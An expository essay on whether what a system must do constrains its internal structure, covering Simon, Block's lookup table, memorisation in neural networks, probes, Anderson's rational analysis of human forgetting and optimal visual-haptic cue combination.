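# Can functional requirements alone predict the internal structure of trained AI systems?

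## What it means to predict structure from function

People who study minds and machines often reason from what a system can do to what it must contain. They infer, for example, that a program that wins at chess must look ahead, or that a language model that gives good directions must hold something like a map. In AI safety, some researchers argue for weightier conclusions, such as that any sufficiently capable model must plan or must have goals. Such an argument starts from a *functional requirement*, which specifies what a system must achieve, in which environments and how well, but not how the system does it. It ends in a claim about *internal structure*, which covers what the system's inner states represent, the steps by which it computes, and the parts that carry out those steps.

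In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon (1996) considered a device that has to count to a thousand. It needs at least a thousand different states, and it must be able to stay in any one of them and move from each to the next. A wheel with 1,080 notches, one every twenty minutes of arc, would work if it had a ratchet to turn and hold it. So would ten electrical switches that represent binary numbers, which have 1,024 possible settings, or transistors. The task sets a minimum number of states but doesn't determine the mechanism or the material.

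### Goal, surroundings and inside

Simon described any adapted thing, living or manufactured, in terms of its goal, the *outer environment* in which it works, and its *inner environment*, meaning its own substance and organisation. When a thing is well adapted, its goal and outer environment are often enough to predict its behaviour. An economist who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often predict how it will change its prices under a new sales tax. Someone looking at Arctic snow can predict that the animals there are white, knowing little more than that they are often hostile to one another, rely on sight and have adapted. The psychologist John Anderson later developed this into a method called *rational analysis*, which derives behaviour from a goal and an environment.

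But Simon himself pointed out that systems with very different internal structures can reach the same goal in the same environment, as birds and aeroplanes do, or weight-driven and battery-driven clocks. Their behaviour is predictable because it hardly depends on their internal structure, so it is also poor evidence about that structure.

A system's internal structure "shows through", in Simon's phrase, where adaptation fails. In ordinary use, a bridge is just a level surface for traffic, and people learn about its materials when somebody overloads it. Similarly, watching a motor that reverses as quickly as its job requires tells us only about the job. If the job requires it to reverse faster than it can, we can learn something from the delay about whatever limits the motor.

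Simon found a richer case in human problem-solving. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, the solver must replace each letter with a different digit so that the sum is correct, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Testing them all at one per minute would take about three years of full-time work, yet people do solve the puzzle, so they are not trying every assignment. Their success therefore reveals something about their procedure, but only if we assume something about how fast people do arithmetic, which is not part of the puzzle. Several procedures also remain possible. A solver might work through the columns from the right and back up at each contradiction, which cuts the search to 68 branches. Or the solver might look for the most constrained column, notice that O + E = O, and conclude that E must be 0 or 9. Simon thought an observer could probably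 tell which strategy a person used, and could learn something about the person's memory from the mistakes, but the observer would learn almost nothing about neurons.

### Four grades of claim

Cognitive scientists usually describe these distinctions using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels, which Cooper and Peebles (2015) set out in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*. The *computational* level covers what a device computes and why. The *algorithmic and representational* level covers the steps it follows and how it represents its data. The *implementation* level covers its physical parts. For the counter, these would be the number of pulses so far, binary notation with carrying, and a row of relays. Marr gave priority to the computational level because he thought the nature of a computation depends more on the problem than on the hardware.

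Cooper and Peebles doubt that the top level can do so much alone. Their example is an earlier study in which Cooper, Yule and Fox modelled people learning to diagnose virtual patients from symptoms. One type of model updated probabilities, another strengthened and weakened associations, and a third tested hypotheses. With suitable extra assumptions about things like bias, noise or forgetting, all three types reproduced the main patterns in people's behaviour.

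Marr's levels classify descriptions of a system. To judge predictions, it helps to classify claims by how much they specify about the system's internal structure, and four grades are enough.

An *as-if claim* is the claim that a system behaves as though it had a certain structure, and nothing more. For example, the counter behaves as though it kept a running total, and nobody needs to open it to check this.

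A stronger claim, an *information claim*, is that the system's inner state or its policy (the rule that selects its next action from its observations and goal) must carry certain information, in whatever form. The counter, for example, needs a different state for each count. If it were in the same state after 412 pulses as after 700, it would respond identically from then on, so it would give a wrong total in at least one case. Distinguishing all the counts takes about ten bits. This proof covers every counter that never errs, whatever its material, provided that it keeps the tally inside itself.

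An *algorithm claim* is about the steps a system follows, for example, that the counter must add in binary and carry. The task doesn't require those steps, because the notched wheel counts correctly without carrying. A *mechanism claim* is stronger, because it also requires identifiable parts to perform the steps. For example, one particular switch might have to flip on every fourth pulse. In a network, the parts might be a group of units or connections.

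Arguments about AI most often have to bridge the gap between information and algorithm. The short web page *Behavior versus structure* illustrates this gap with quicksort and bubblesort, which produce the same ordered lists by quite different steps. Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that compute it. But a function may have a minimum running time, so a functional requirement can partly constrain internal structure when combined with a limit on time or size.

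### The giant lookup table

The standard counterexample to algorithm claims is a machine that looks up its replies instead of working them out. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines every conversation that two people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. A team of programmers picks out those in which one party's replies are all sensible and stores them. Each time the interrogator types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. In Block's view, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would converse as well as a person.

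Block wanted to show that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He did not conclude that only one kind of process counts as intelligent, and he explicitly allowed for Martians whose thinking is unlike ours. Anyone who holds that every system capable of sensible conversation must reason, plan or model its listener has to explain why his lookup table is not an exception. The table is a counterexample to the claim that sensible conversation requires a particular algorithm, but it is consistent with the claim that it requires particular information, since the table contains the information about which replies make sense.

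McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, raised two objections to the example. The first was the table's size. Even if the interrogator must mostly use the 10,000 most common words and stay under 85 words a turn, a single turn has about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle. The second was that something has to fill in the entries. An automatic procedure could in principle generate the table from a working computer model of a mind, and McDermott argued that nobody could then simply dismiss the table as mindless. This suggests looking for the reasoning in whatever process built the machine, though it doesn't show that the machine must reason while it answers.

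A limit on program size ought to exclude a lookup table if the table is too big to exist. Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposed such a limit as a step towards a *selection theorem*, a proof that systems which perform well must have some structural property. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculated how large the limit needs to be. Suppose a black box gives correct answers to M different inputs, all with different outputs. A table needs a distinct code for each of these 2M inputs and outputs, which takes at least 2M × log₂(2M) bits, or about 22,000 bits for a thousand tests. If the program in the box is shorter than this, we can conclude that it is not a table, which we could not conclude from any number of tests without knowing the program's length.

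This result is modest. The box may be computing a different function that agrees on the inputs tested. It may also be a hybrid. For example, a program that squares the last digit of a number could find the digit by rule and then look up its square in a table of ten rows. One commenter on Harwood's post remarked that almost all real programs mix algorithm and lookup. That seems right, and it makes the question of whether a program uses a table less useful than it first appears.

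Another way to exclude tables is to demand success in more and more situations. In *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, Winter Cross notes that in any one finite environment, a large enough table can get arbitrarily close to the best possible performance. Cross therefore considers an infinite series of growing environments, and policies that run on a machine with finitely many states. A table has finitely many entries and takes one default action on all other inputs, so a policy whose success grows faster than that of any fixed action cannot be a table. Such a policy must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. A finite machine can only do that by revisiting states, so its state diagram must contain at least two separate loops.

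Two loops fall far short of a planner. Excluding the table also doesn't rule out other simple solutions. Altair points out that in mazes without loops, following the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the exit, with no map or foresight. If a task has an easy solution that nobody noticed, the system's structure may be unexpectedly trivial.

### What training is likely to produce

The claims so far have been about every possible system, so one counterexample is enough to refute any of them, even one too large to fit in the universe. The table does not refute a claim about the systems that training is likely to produce, but establishing such a claim requires facts about training, not only about the task.

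A neural network is in effect a long arithmetic formula. Its adjustable numbers are called *weights*, or parameters. A toy model has thousands of them, and a language model has billions. When an input arrives, the network multiplies and adds its way through a series of layers, producing intermediate numbers called *activations*. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still change with every input. Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs the network on examples, computes the *training loss*, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. It repeats this many times. Engineers choose the shape of the formula, the examples and the loss, but nobody writes the steps by which the finished network reaches its answers.

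Large language models are too small to be complete tables of their training examples. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and found that GPT-type models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. The paper mentions a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), around 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, that model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the text. Even compressed, perhaps tenfold, the text would far exceed the model's capacity. When trained on ordinary text, the models memorised until their capacity filled, then memorised less about particular passages as they began to generalise. A model could still combine general rules with a large stock of memorised passages.

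Small networks often have room for the whole table of answers, and then the speed of learning matters more than space. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Each network saw half of all the problems. With a clock of 113 hours, their estimates imply that about 55,000 weights are enough to memorise every training answer. Many networks with room to memorise did not do so first. Over a range of sizes above the memorising threshold, networks learned to answer the unseen problems with no delay after the training ones.

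To explain this, Song and Ye separately timed how long a network of a given size takes to memorise an equal amount of random answers and how long it takes to get unseen division problems right. In smaller networks, generalising takes less time than memorising. Larger networks do both faster, but memorising speeds up more, and past a certain size they memorise first and generalise later, a delay researchers call *grokking*. Across ten clock sizes, the network size at which the two times cross predicted the order of the observed onsets of grokking almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.988), though it typically overestimated the size at onset by about 48 per cent.

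Training may therefore not find a memorising solution first, even when the network has ample room for one. However, the size of the prediction error varied with the training settings, and the measured storage capacity was 0.785 bits per weight, compared with the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues found in their experiments. Training therefore does not always produce the same result. A high score on unseen problems shows that the network has something better than a list of the training answers, but it does not identify the algorithm.

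### Looking inside a network

Going further requires examining the network's internals. Researchers have all the weights and can record every activation, but these raw numbers alone are not an explanation. One common tool is the *probe*, a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations and the true value of the quantity for each, fits the probe on some of the records and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test, the activations contain information about the quantity. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might compute the quantity from information that the network never combines.

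Success with a probe still does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. Suppose a counter has two rows of ten switches that both keep the count, but only the upper row is connected to the display. A probe will read the count perfectly from either row, but flipping a switch changes the display only if the switch is in the upper row. The equivalent of flipping a switch in a network is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the internal activations, made to see whether the output changes as predicted.

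Neuroscientists know the same difficulty as the problem of *reverse inference*. Activity in a brain region during a task does not establish that the region performs a particular function because, as Cooper and Peebles point out, one function may depend on a network of regions, and one region may serve several functions. Cooper and Peebles value studies of patients with brain damage as separate evidence, since these show what a person can no longer do when a part stops working, and they trust a conclusion most when imaging and damage studies agree. Intervening on a trained network is a far more precise version of the same test, but it can also mislead. A change that no real input would cause may push the network into behaviour it never otherwise shows, and a part that matters may seem to do nothing if another part can take over.

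Three questions apply to any case in which someone has inferred structure from function. The first is whether they made the prediction before anyone saw the inside, since explanations are easy to produce afterwards, as the three models of medical diagnosis show. The second is what they assumed beyond the task itself, about speed, size, training or the materials available. In the puzzle of DONALD and GERALD, the prediction depended mostly on the assumption about human speed. The third is which grade of claim the evidence confirmed. A researcher looking for a mechanism may run a probe and get an excellent score, but that result confirms only that the information is there.

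## Human forgetting and the statistics of the environment

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about how people picture things in their minds. Some, including Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn, thought the mind stores visual information in a spatial form, rather like a picture. Others, including Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson, thought it stores everything as *propositions*, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "the knight attacks the king". Both sides relied on experiments that measured how quickly and accurately people do visual tasks. Anderson came to think that no such experiment could settle the question.

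### Pictures or propositions

A theory of representation makes no predictions until it also specifies the processes that use the representation. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, distinguished three such processes, which encode what the person sees, transform the resulting internal state, and turn the final state into a response. He proved that a theory with one kind of internal state can usually mimic a theory with another kind. Suppose a function *f* maps each state of the first theory to its own state in the second, and both *f* and its inverse are computable. If the first theory transforms its states by a process *T*, the second can translate its state back, apply *T*, and translate the result forward again. It will then give the same response as the first theory to every stimulus. If it can complete all three steps in the time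 that *T* alone takes in the first theory, the reaction times will match as well.

There is often a simpler way for one theory to mimic another. In an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, people saw tilted letters and had to decide whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. A picture theory might represent the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, which the mind turns in small steps until it is upright and can be compared with a stored letter. Anderson's propositional version lists the six line segments of an R, with their lengths, the angles between them and their angles to an axis. To rotate the letter, the mind only has to change the angles to the axis, again in small steps. If a step is ten degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes twelve steps in both models, so both predict that people will be slower with letters that are further from upright. Anderson thought that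 assuming a number changes in small, slow steps was no more arbitrary than assuming a grid turns that way.

The two models differ in the form of their internal states but pass through the same orientations in the same order. Anderson accepted that the difference between them was almost meaningless at this level of abstraction.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories, and he argued that a difference in representation can change performance qualitatively. The objection is reasonable because the theorem covers only theories that preserve the same distinctions. If a grid is so coarse that two similar letters look identical on it, its states cannot be translated one-to-one into those of a list that distinguishes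 the letters. Anderson's assumption that the mimic translates as fast as it needs to is also generous. He could make it because nobody knew the brain's limits well enough to contradict him. Anderson answered Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

Even in 1978, Anderson's claim was only about behaviour, and he conceded that other considerations, such as parsimony and efficiency, could narrow the choice. If memory for faces obeys the same laws as memory for sentences, the simplest theory uses a single code for both. But efficiency favoured several codes. The programming language INTERLISP had separate formats for lists, arrays and strings because forcing an array into a list made programs much slower, and by analogy Anderson expected a well-designed mind to have three codes. He thought such arguments might show how many codes there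 are, but not whether any of them is pictorial.

Physiological evidence could in principle settle the matter, but the evidence available in 1978 did not. Damage to the left side of the brain tends to harm language and damage to the right side tends to harm spatial skills, but this might be because the two sides store different procedures that both work on propositions.

### Rational analysis

Ten years later, Anderson was defending rational analysis, which largely avoids the question of what is inside the head. By then, psychologists had several computer models of the whole mind, called *cognitive architectures*, and defended each one by citing experimental results it explained especially well. In *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, Anderson (1988) argued that these results reveal a lot about the world people live in and very little about the inside of the head.

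One of his examples came from his own architecture, ACT*. People are slower to recognise a sentence such as "The lawyer is in the park" if they have learned many other facts about the lawyer. In ACT*, this happens because a fixed amount of activation spreads from the concept *lawyer* and divides among all the facts connected to it. Anderson now offered another explanation, that if somebody knows *n* facts about the lawyer, a mention of the lawyer makes each of them relevant with a probability of about 1/*n*, so a well-adapted memory should give each fact less priority as *n* grows. In an earlier experiment, he had tested some facts more often than others to separate their probability from their number, and he found that their probability mattered rather than their number. The brain might still use spreading activation to keep track of the probabilities.

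Anderson set out the method in six steps:

1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
3. Make the fewest possible assumptions about the costs of computation.
4. Derive the optimal behaviour from the first three steps.
5. Compare it with the results of experiments.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions and start again.

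Anderson treated optimality as a hypothesis to test, since evolution often fails to optimise. One attraction of his method was that researchers can check assumptions about the environment independently, which is hard to do with assumptions about hidden mechanisms. The drawback is that researchers can learn almost nothing about mechanism from the results. He thought that, for any given analysis, every architecture could be arranged to produce the optimal behaviour. In the terms used earlier, rational analysis is meant to support an as-if claim and leaves the algorithm open.

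### Why forgetting slows down

Human memory was his most developed example. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited for between 20 minutes and 31 days, and measured how much effort he saved when he learned them again. Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), fitted his results with the formula

P = 47.56 × T^(−0.126)

where P is the percentage saved and T is the delay in hours. After one day (T = 24) the formula gives 31.9 per cent, and after 31 days (T = 744) it gives 20.7 per cent. About a third of what remained at one hour is gone after a day, but it takes the next month to lose another third.

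This is a *power function*, in which memory falls by the same fraction, here about a quarter, with every tenfold increase in the delay. Many psychologists had expected an exponential function, in which memory falls by the same fraction every hour, as in radioactive decay. But an exponential curve through the one-hour and one-day values would fall almost to zero by 31 days.

Anderson and Schooler looked for the reason in the function of memory. A person has a vast number of memories and can't have all of them ready at once, so the best policy is to give priority to those the person is most likely to need. They called the probability that a person needs a memory now its *need probability*, *p*. If considering a memory takes effort *C* and retrieving the right one brings a gain *G*, an optimal system considers memories in descending order of *p* and stops when *C* > *pG*. If *G* is 200 times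 *C*, it should ignore every memory with less than a 1 in 200 chance of being needed.

Anderson and Schooler preferred a parallel version of this process, in which likelier memories get more resources, although the description sounds like a search through memories one at a time. They also wrote that their analysis does not commit them to any retrieval mechanism, and that memory need not perform explicit statistical calculations.

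To get predictions from the rule, they needed to know how need probability depends on past use. In 1988, Anderson borrowed a mathematical model of library loans, in which books differ in desirability and become less desirable as they age. He proposed that the same patterns hold for human memory. For the 1991 paper, he and Schooler counted actual demands on people's memories.

They used three sources. The first was 730 days of *New York Times* headlines from 1986 and 1987, where they treated each word as requiring the reader to remember what it refers to. The second was recorded speech to children, where each word requires the child to recall its meaning. The third was almost five years of Anderson's email, where each message requires him to recall something about the sender. For headlines and email, they tested how well an item's record over 100 days predicted whether it would appear on the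 101st day. For speech, they used 100 utterances instead of 100 days.

The chance that a word would appear in the next day's headlines equalled the proportion of past days on which it had appeared. For example, "Reagan" appeared on 52 days of one 100-day period, and words that common had roughly an even chance of appearing the next day. For speech, the chance was 0.76 times the past proportion, and for email 0.9 times, because new words and new senders kept appearing.

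The result for recency resembled human forgetting more closely. In all three sources, the odds that an item would appear fell as a power function of the time since it last appeared, and an exponential function did not fit. The exponents were 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email. For headlines, a tenfold increase in that time reduced the odds by more than 80%.

### The right shape at the wrong speed

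These exponents are far from the 0.126 fitted to Ebbinghaus's data, so the odds of needing a word decline much faster than his savings did. Anderson and Schooler did not count this against their theory, because they predicted only the shape of the forgetting curve.

If the mind considers memories in order of need odds, the time it takes to retrieve one depends on how many others rank higher, and therefore on how need odds vary across all of a person's memories. Anderson and Schooler assumed that most memories have odds near zero and a few have high odds, just as most words are rare and a few are very common. In distributions like this, the density at a value *x* is often proportional to *x*^(−*k*). If need odds decline as a power of delay with exponent *c*, retrieval time then grows as a power of delay with exponent *c*(*k* − 1). Headlines have a *c* of 0.73, so this exponent would be 0.73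 if *k* were 2 and 0.365 if *k* were 1.5. A *k* of 2 is common for things such as words and firms, but Anderson and Schooler had no measurement of *k* for human memories.

They made a similar argument for the odds of recall. Here the exponent depends on how noisy the mind's estimates of need odds are. Ebbinghaus measured savings, which are neither a time nor a rate of recall, so explaining his curve requires the further assumption that a power function remains roughly a power function when the scale of measurement changes. The theory therefore allows forgetting at almost any rate, but it excludes exponential forgetting, which had been the simplest guess.

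The *spacing effect*, which most theories of memory had failed to explain, was a more demanding test. In an experiment by Arthur Glenberg, people studied pairs of items in two sessions and then took a memory test. They did better with sessions close together if the test came soon after the second session, but better with sessions far apart if the test came much later.

Anderson and Schooler selected words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days of headlines and found the same reversal. It also appeared in speech and in email. An explanation is that a word that appears twice in one week and then vanishes probably belonged to a passing story, whereas a word that appears twice several weeks apart is more likely to be a lasting topic. The need for closely spaced items should then decline faster, which is what they found:

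| Source | Exponent, all items | Two uses less than 10 units apart | Two uses at least 10 units apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (days) | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Speech to children (utterances) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Email senders (days) | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.48 |

Most of the exponents are smaller when every item has exactly two earlier uses. Common items tend to have appeared recently, so the first column mixes the effects of recency and frequency. The decay rate measured in the environment therefore depends on how one counts, which is another reason not to expect it to match the rate Ebbinghaus found.

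The spacing effect also supports a modest claim about what information memory holds. Suppose people study two items the same number of times, and the same time has passed since the last session for each, but they recall the items at different rates because the gaps between sessions differed. Something in memory must then differ according to the gap. A difference in the strength of two connections would be enough, so memory need not store a date or a probability.

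Anderson and Schooler then wrote a formula in which each use of a memory adds some strength, which decays as a power function of time, and decays faster if the use came soon after an earlier one. With suitable settings, the formula reproduced the practice, forgetting and spacing results. But they had built the power function into it, and they set the basic decay rate at 0.125 for Glenberg's experiment and 1.5 for another. They presented the formula as a mathematical description and thought an explanation of the underlying process would have to come from the nervous system.

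### How much did the environment explain?

Herbert Simon, Anderson's colleague at Carnegie Mellon, objected that the predictions came mainly from auxiliary assumptions in the model of the environment. He argued more generally that predictions from optimality depend at least as much on what the theorist assumes about people's goals, knowledge and limits as on optimality itself. This criticism was fair for the version based on library loans, which assumed particular mathematical distributions for desirability and for the timing of loans. Anderson and Schooler replied that the predictions directly reflect the structure of the environment, and they counted headlines partly to show this.

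The counts remove part of the objection, since the power functions and the spacing effect appeared without any of the library assumptions. But the step from need odds to behaviour still depends on assumptions about the order of search, the distribution of odds and the noise. The researchers also chose to count a word in a headline as a demand on memory.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer asked whether Anderson had really studied the environment, as the second step requires. He suspected that Anderson had started from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, and assumed that the world had whatever structure made the theorem easy to apply. His example was Anderson's analysis of how people form categories, which assumed that features vary independently within a category. In nature they often don't, and doctors rely on symptoms that occur together. The memory research is much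 less open to this charge because Anderson and Schooler collected data from newspaper headlines and one professor's email, although these are a small sample of what people have to remember.

Anderson has since accepted much of this in an encyclopedia article, *Rational Analysis* (Anderson, 2025). He acknowledges that most such models lack hard evidence that they describe human environments, which is why critics call them "just-so stories", and that most rational analyses explain results psychologists already had. The 1991 paper also explained a known result, since Ebbinghaus published his forgetting curve in 1885, but its headline counts were new and could have contradicted the theory.

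The early databases were too small for quantitative predictions about experiments. In 2023, Anderson, Schooler and three colleagues revisited the question using much larger ones, including Twitter messages and Reddit comments. The link between memory and the environment survived. According to Anderson, the new data led them to change their original model of the environment and also gave precise predictions for further memory experiments.

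Averaging also complicates any argument from the shape of a curve. Suppose half of all news stories lose 50 per cent of their remaining mentions every day, and the other half lose 5 per cent. Each story declines exponentially, but total mentions fall by more than a quarter on the first day and by only about 5 per cent a day after ten days. Anyone who saw only the total might think that individual stories fade more and more slowly. The same can happen when researchers average the forgetting curves of different people. The curves for memory and headlines might therefore be similar merely because both combine different rates of decline. Averaging would not explain the spacing effect so easily, which is one reason the spacing effect is better evidence than the forgetting curve.

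### Changing what people need to remember

If forgetting adapts to need probability, changing that probability should change forgetting. Richard Anderson (not John), Tweney and colleagues tested this in *Need probability affects retention* (1997). Twenty students memorised three numbers at a time and then read other numbers aloud for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds. On some trials they then had to recall the original three, and on others the screen told them there was no test. For one group, the chance of a test rose from 29 per cent after the shortest delay to 100 per cent after the longest, and for the other it fell from 100 to 29 per cent.

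Recall declined more steeply in the group whose chance of a test fell with delay, as the theory predicts. A second experiment, with 30 students, compared a falling chance of a test with a constant one. The effect was weaker and appeared only in the later trials, perhaps because the students needed longer to learn a less obvious pattern. These experiments are stronger evidence than the 1991 comparison because the researchers changed how likely a memory was to be needed, and the rate of forgetting changed with it.

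The curve kept the same shape in every condition, with a power function fitting the average results better than an exponential function, a logarithmic function or a straight line. In the group whose chance of a test rose with delay, the students' recall still fell along a power function, only less steeply, although a perfectly adapted memory would presumably have held the numbers at least as well for 16 seconds as for one. Richard Anderson and colleagues concluded that the power law constrains how memory can adapt.

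This makes the explanation from headlines less convincing, because it was meant to explain the shape. If the shape stays the same when the need changes, it may come from how memory works, much as we can learn something about Simon's overworked motor from its delay. A defender of rational analysis can answer that half an hour in a laboratory is too short to undo adaptation to a lifetime of declining need. The experiment can't decide between these explanations, and averaging could have affected its curves too.

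It also did not identify how the students adapted. Recall after the shortest delays was similar in both groups, which suggests that the students adapted during the delay, perhaps by silently rehearsing the numbers when they expected a test. But they told the researchers that they could not rehearse while reading aloud. They might instead have memorised the numbers better at the start, with the benefit hidden after one second because almost everyone did well at that point. Richard Anderson and colleagues noted that the theory is compatible with many mechanisms.

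John Anderson has since used rational analysis to choose a mechanism for his own models. ACT-R, the successor to ACT*, calculates how available each memory is in a way that comes from his analysis of need probability, and other researchers have adopted similar calculations in their models. These models should reproduce the main facts about forgetting because their designers chose the calculation to do so, so their success is weak evidence that the brain performs the same calculation.

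## Combining sight and touch: what optimal perception shows about the brain

Forgetting is hard to test for optimality because nobody knows how likely a person is to need each memory. Perception is easier to test because experimenters can measure almost everything the optimal answer depends on. When someone looks at an object while holding it, sight and touch each provide an estimate of its size, and a little algebra gives the best way to combine them.

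### The best weighted average

Suppose sight gives the estimate x₁ and touch gives x₂. Both are right on average, but independent random errors make them vary, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The observer takes a weighted average, w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, whose variance (the square of its standard deviation) is

w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂²

This is smallest when ws₁² = (1 − w)s₂², so the best weight for sight is

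w = s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²)

Each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its estimate. With these weights, the combined estimate has a variance of s₁²s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²), which is lower than the variance of sight or touch alone.

If the standard deviations are 1 mm for sight and 2 mm for touch, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. An object that looks 56 mm high and feels 51 mm high is then most likely to be about 55 mm high. The combined standard deviation is √0.8, or about 0.89 mm. A plain average would have a standard deviation of 1.12 mm, which is worse than using sight alone.

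Small errors in the weights reduce precision only slightly, though. Giving sight a weight of 0.7 or 0.9 raises the standard deviation only to 0.92 mm. It is therefore hard to tell an optimal observer from one whose weights are only roughly right by measuring precision alone, so an experiment needs to measure the weights too.

### Judging the height of a bar

In Ernst and Banks (2002), four people judged the height of a virtual bar, which averaged 55 mm. They saw it through stereo glasses as a pattern of dots standing out from a background, and felt it between finger and thumb using devices that pushed back as a solid object would. To make sight less reliable, the researchers shifted the dots randomly in depth, over a range of 0, 67, 133 or 200 per cent of the distance between the bar and the background.

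The researchers measured each sense alone by asking people which of two bars was taller. By touch, people chose correctly 84 per cent of the time when the heights differed by about 8.5 per cent. By sight, the difference needed for the same accuracy rose from 4 per cent with no visual noise to 20 per cent with the most. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations of the estimates from each sense, so an optimal observer would give sight a weight of about 0.82 with no noise and 0.15 with the most.

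The researchers then showed people bars whose visible and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm, and found which ordinary bar, with matching visible and felt heights, seemed equally tall. If a bar that looks 58 mm high and feels 52 mm high seems as tall as an ordinary 57 mm bar, sight has a weight of five-sixths, because 57 is five-sixths of the way from 52 to 58. As the visual noise increased, people's judgements moved from the visible height towards the felt height, roughly as predicted. Their precision when using both senses was also close to the prediction. Nobody noticed that the two heights differed. The noise level changed randomly between trials, so people must have adjusted their weights within the one second they had with each bar.

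This is better evidence than the match between forgetting and newspaper headlines, because Ernst and Banks predicted the actual weights, not just the shape of a curve, from separate measurements of each sense. But they could not have made those predictions from the task alone. They needed to know how noisy each person's senses were, and they assumed that the errors were independent and that people had no prior expectations about the height. They also kept the conflicts between the senses small, and thought that people might disregard one sense if the two disagreed too much.

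### From weights to probabilities

Many researchers argue from such results that if people weight their senses by reliability, the brain must represent how uncertain each sense is, and that it probably does so with probability distributions that it combines by Bayes' theorem. Such a brain would have advantages. For example, when judging the distance to a steep drop, it helps to know how far off the estimate might be (Landy, Banks and Knill, 2011).

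The premise that perception is optimal is only roughly true. People and monkeys can use both vision and the inner ear's sense of motion to judge which way they are moving. *Effect of vibration during visual-inertial integration on human heading perception* (2018) reports that in several studies, they gave the inner ear more weight on average than its reliability justified. This overweighting came from one of three monkeys and two of seven people. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* (2025) reports that people also underestimate the noise in their own hearing. Someone who thinks their hearing is more precise than it is will rely on it too much.

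Even so, an information claim follows from the experiment with the bars. People relied less on sight when the dots were noisier, so something in the brain must have varied with the noise before they answered. The dots were visibly scattered, so the brain might simply rely more on touch when it sees more scatter, without representing a probability.

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, showed how an observer could combine cues almost optimally by a process that is little like Bayesian calculation. They concluded that near-ideal performance is necessary for the claim that the brain does Bayesian calculation, but only weak evidence for it. An observer could learn by trial and error which response works in each situation and store the results in something like a lookup table.

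### The transfer test

Maloney and Mamassian proposed a way to tell the two kinds of observer apart. For example, a target might usually appear near a certain spot, while a cluster of dots gives a rough clue to where it is now. The best guess is a weighted average of the usual spot and the centre of the dots. People practise with two amounts of scatter in the dots, and then the experimenter introduces a third. An observer that separately stores how much the target moves around and how unreliable the dots are can work out the new weight immediately. An observer that relies on a table has no entry for the new scatter, so it needs more practice with feedback. Researchers call immediate success *Bayesian transfer*.

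The results are mixed. Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, count a reaching experiment by Hudson, Maloney and Landy as a pass. People first practised reaching for a target in a set time, which gave them a chance to learn how variable their timing was. They were then scored under new rules, for example winning 5 points for arriving in one period and losing 15 for arriving in a neighbouring one. They chose nearly optimal times and showed no obvious trend of learning. A simulated learner that adjusted its timing after each penalty or miss did not reproduce their pattern of reaches.

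People did worse when they had more to learn. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) asked 26 people to use eight dots to find one of two hidden octopuses, one of which roamed more widely than the other. After 900 trials, the researchers introduced a wider scatter of dots. For the roaming octopus, their formula implies that an ideal observer should immediately reduce its weight on the dots from about 0.85 to 0.58. The participants' weights fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, the researchers told 12 other people that one octopus tended to stay in one area while the other moved around. These participants did reduce their weights significantly, but they still relied on the dots far more than they should have. Learning a table doesn't explain the first result well either, because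 people's weights for the new dots did not improve with practice.

A person may transfer knowledge perfectly but start with a poor estimate of how much the target moves. To account for this, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, predicted how much each participant's weight should change given that person's own estimates, then divided the actual change by the predicted one. A score of 1 means full transfer and 0 means none. In their first experiment, with 255 people across two samples, typical scores were around 0.5.

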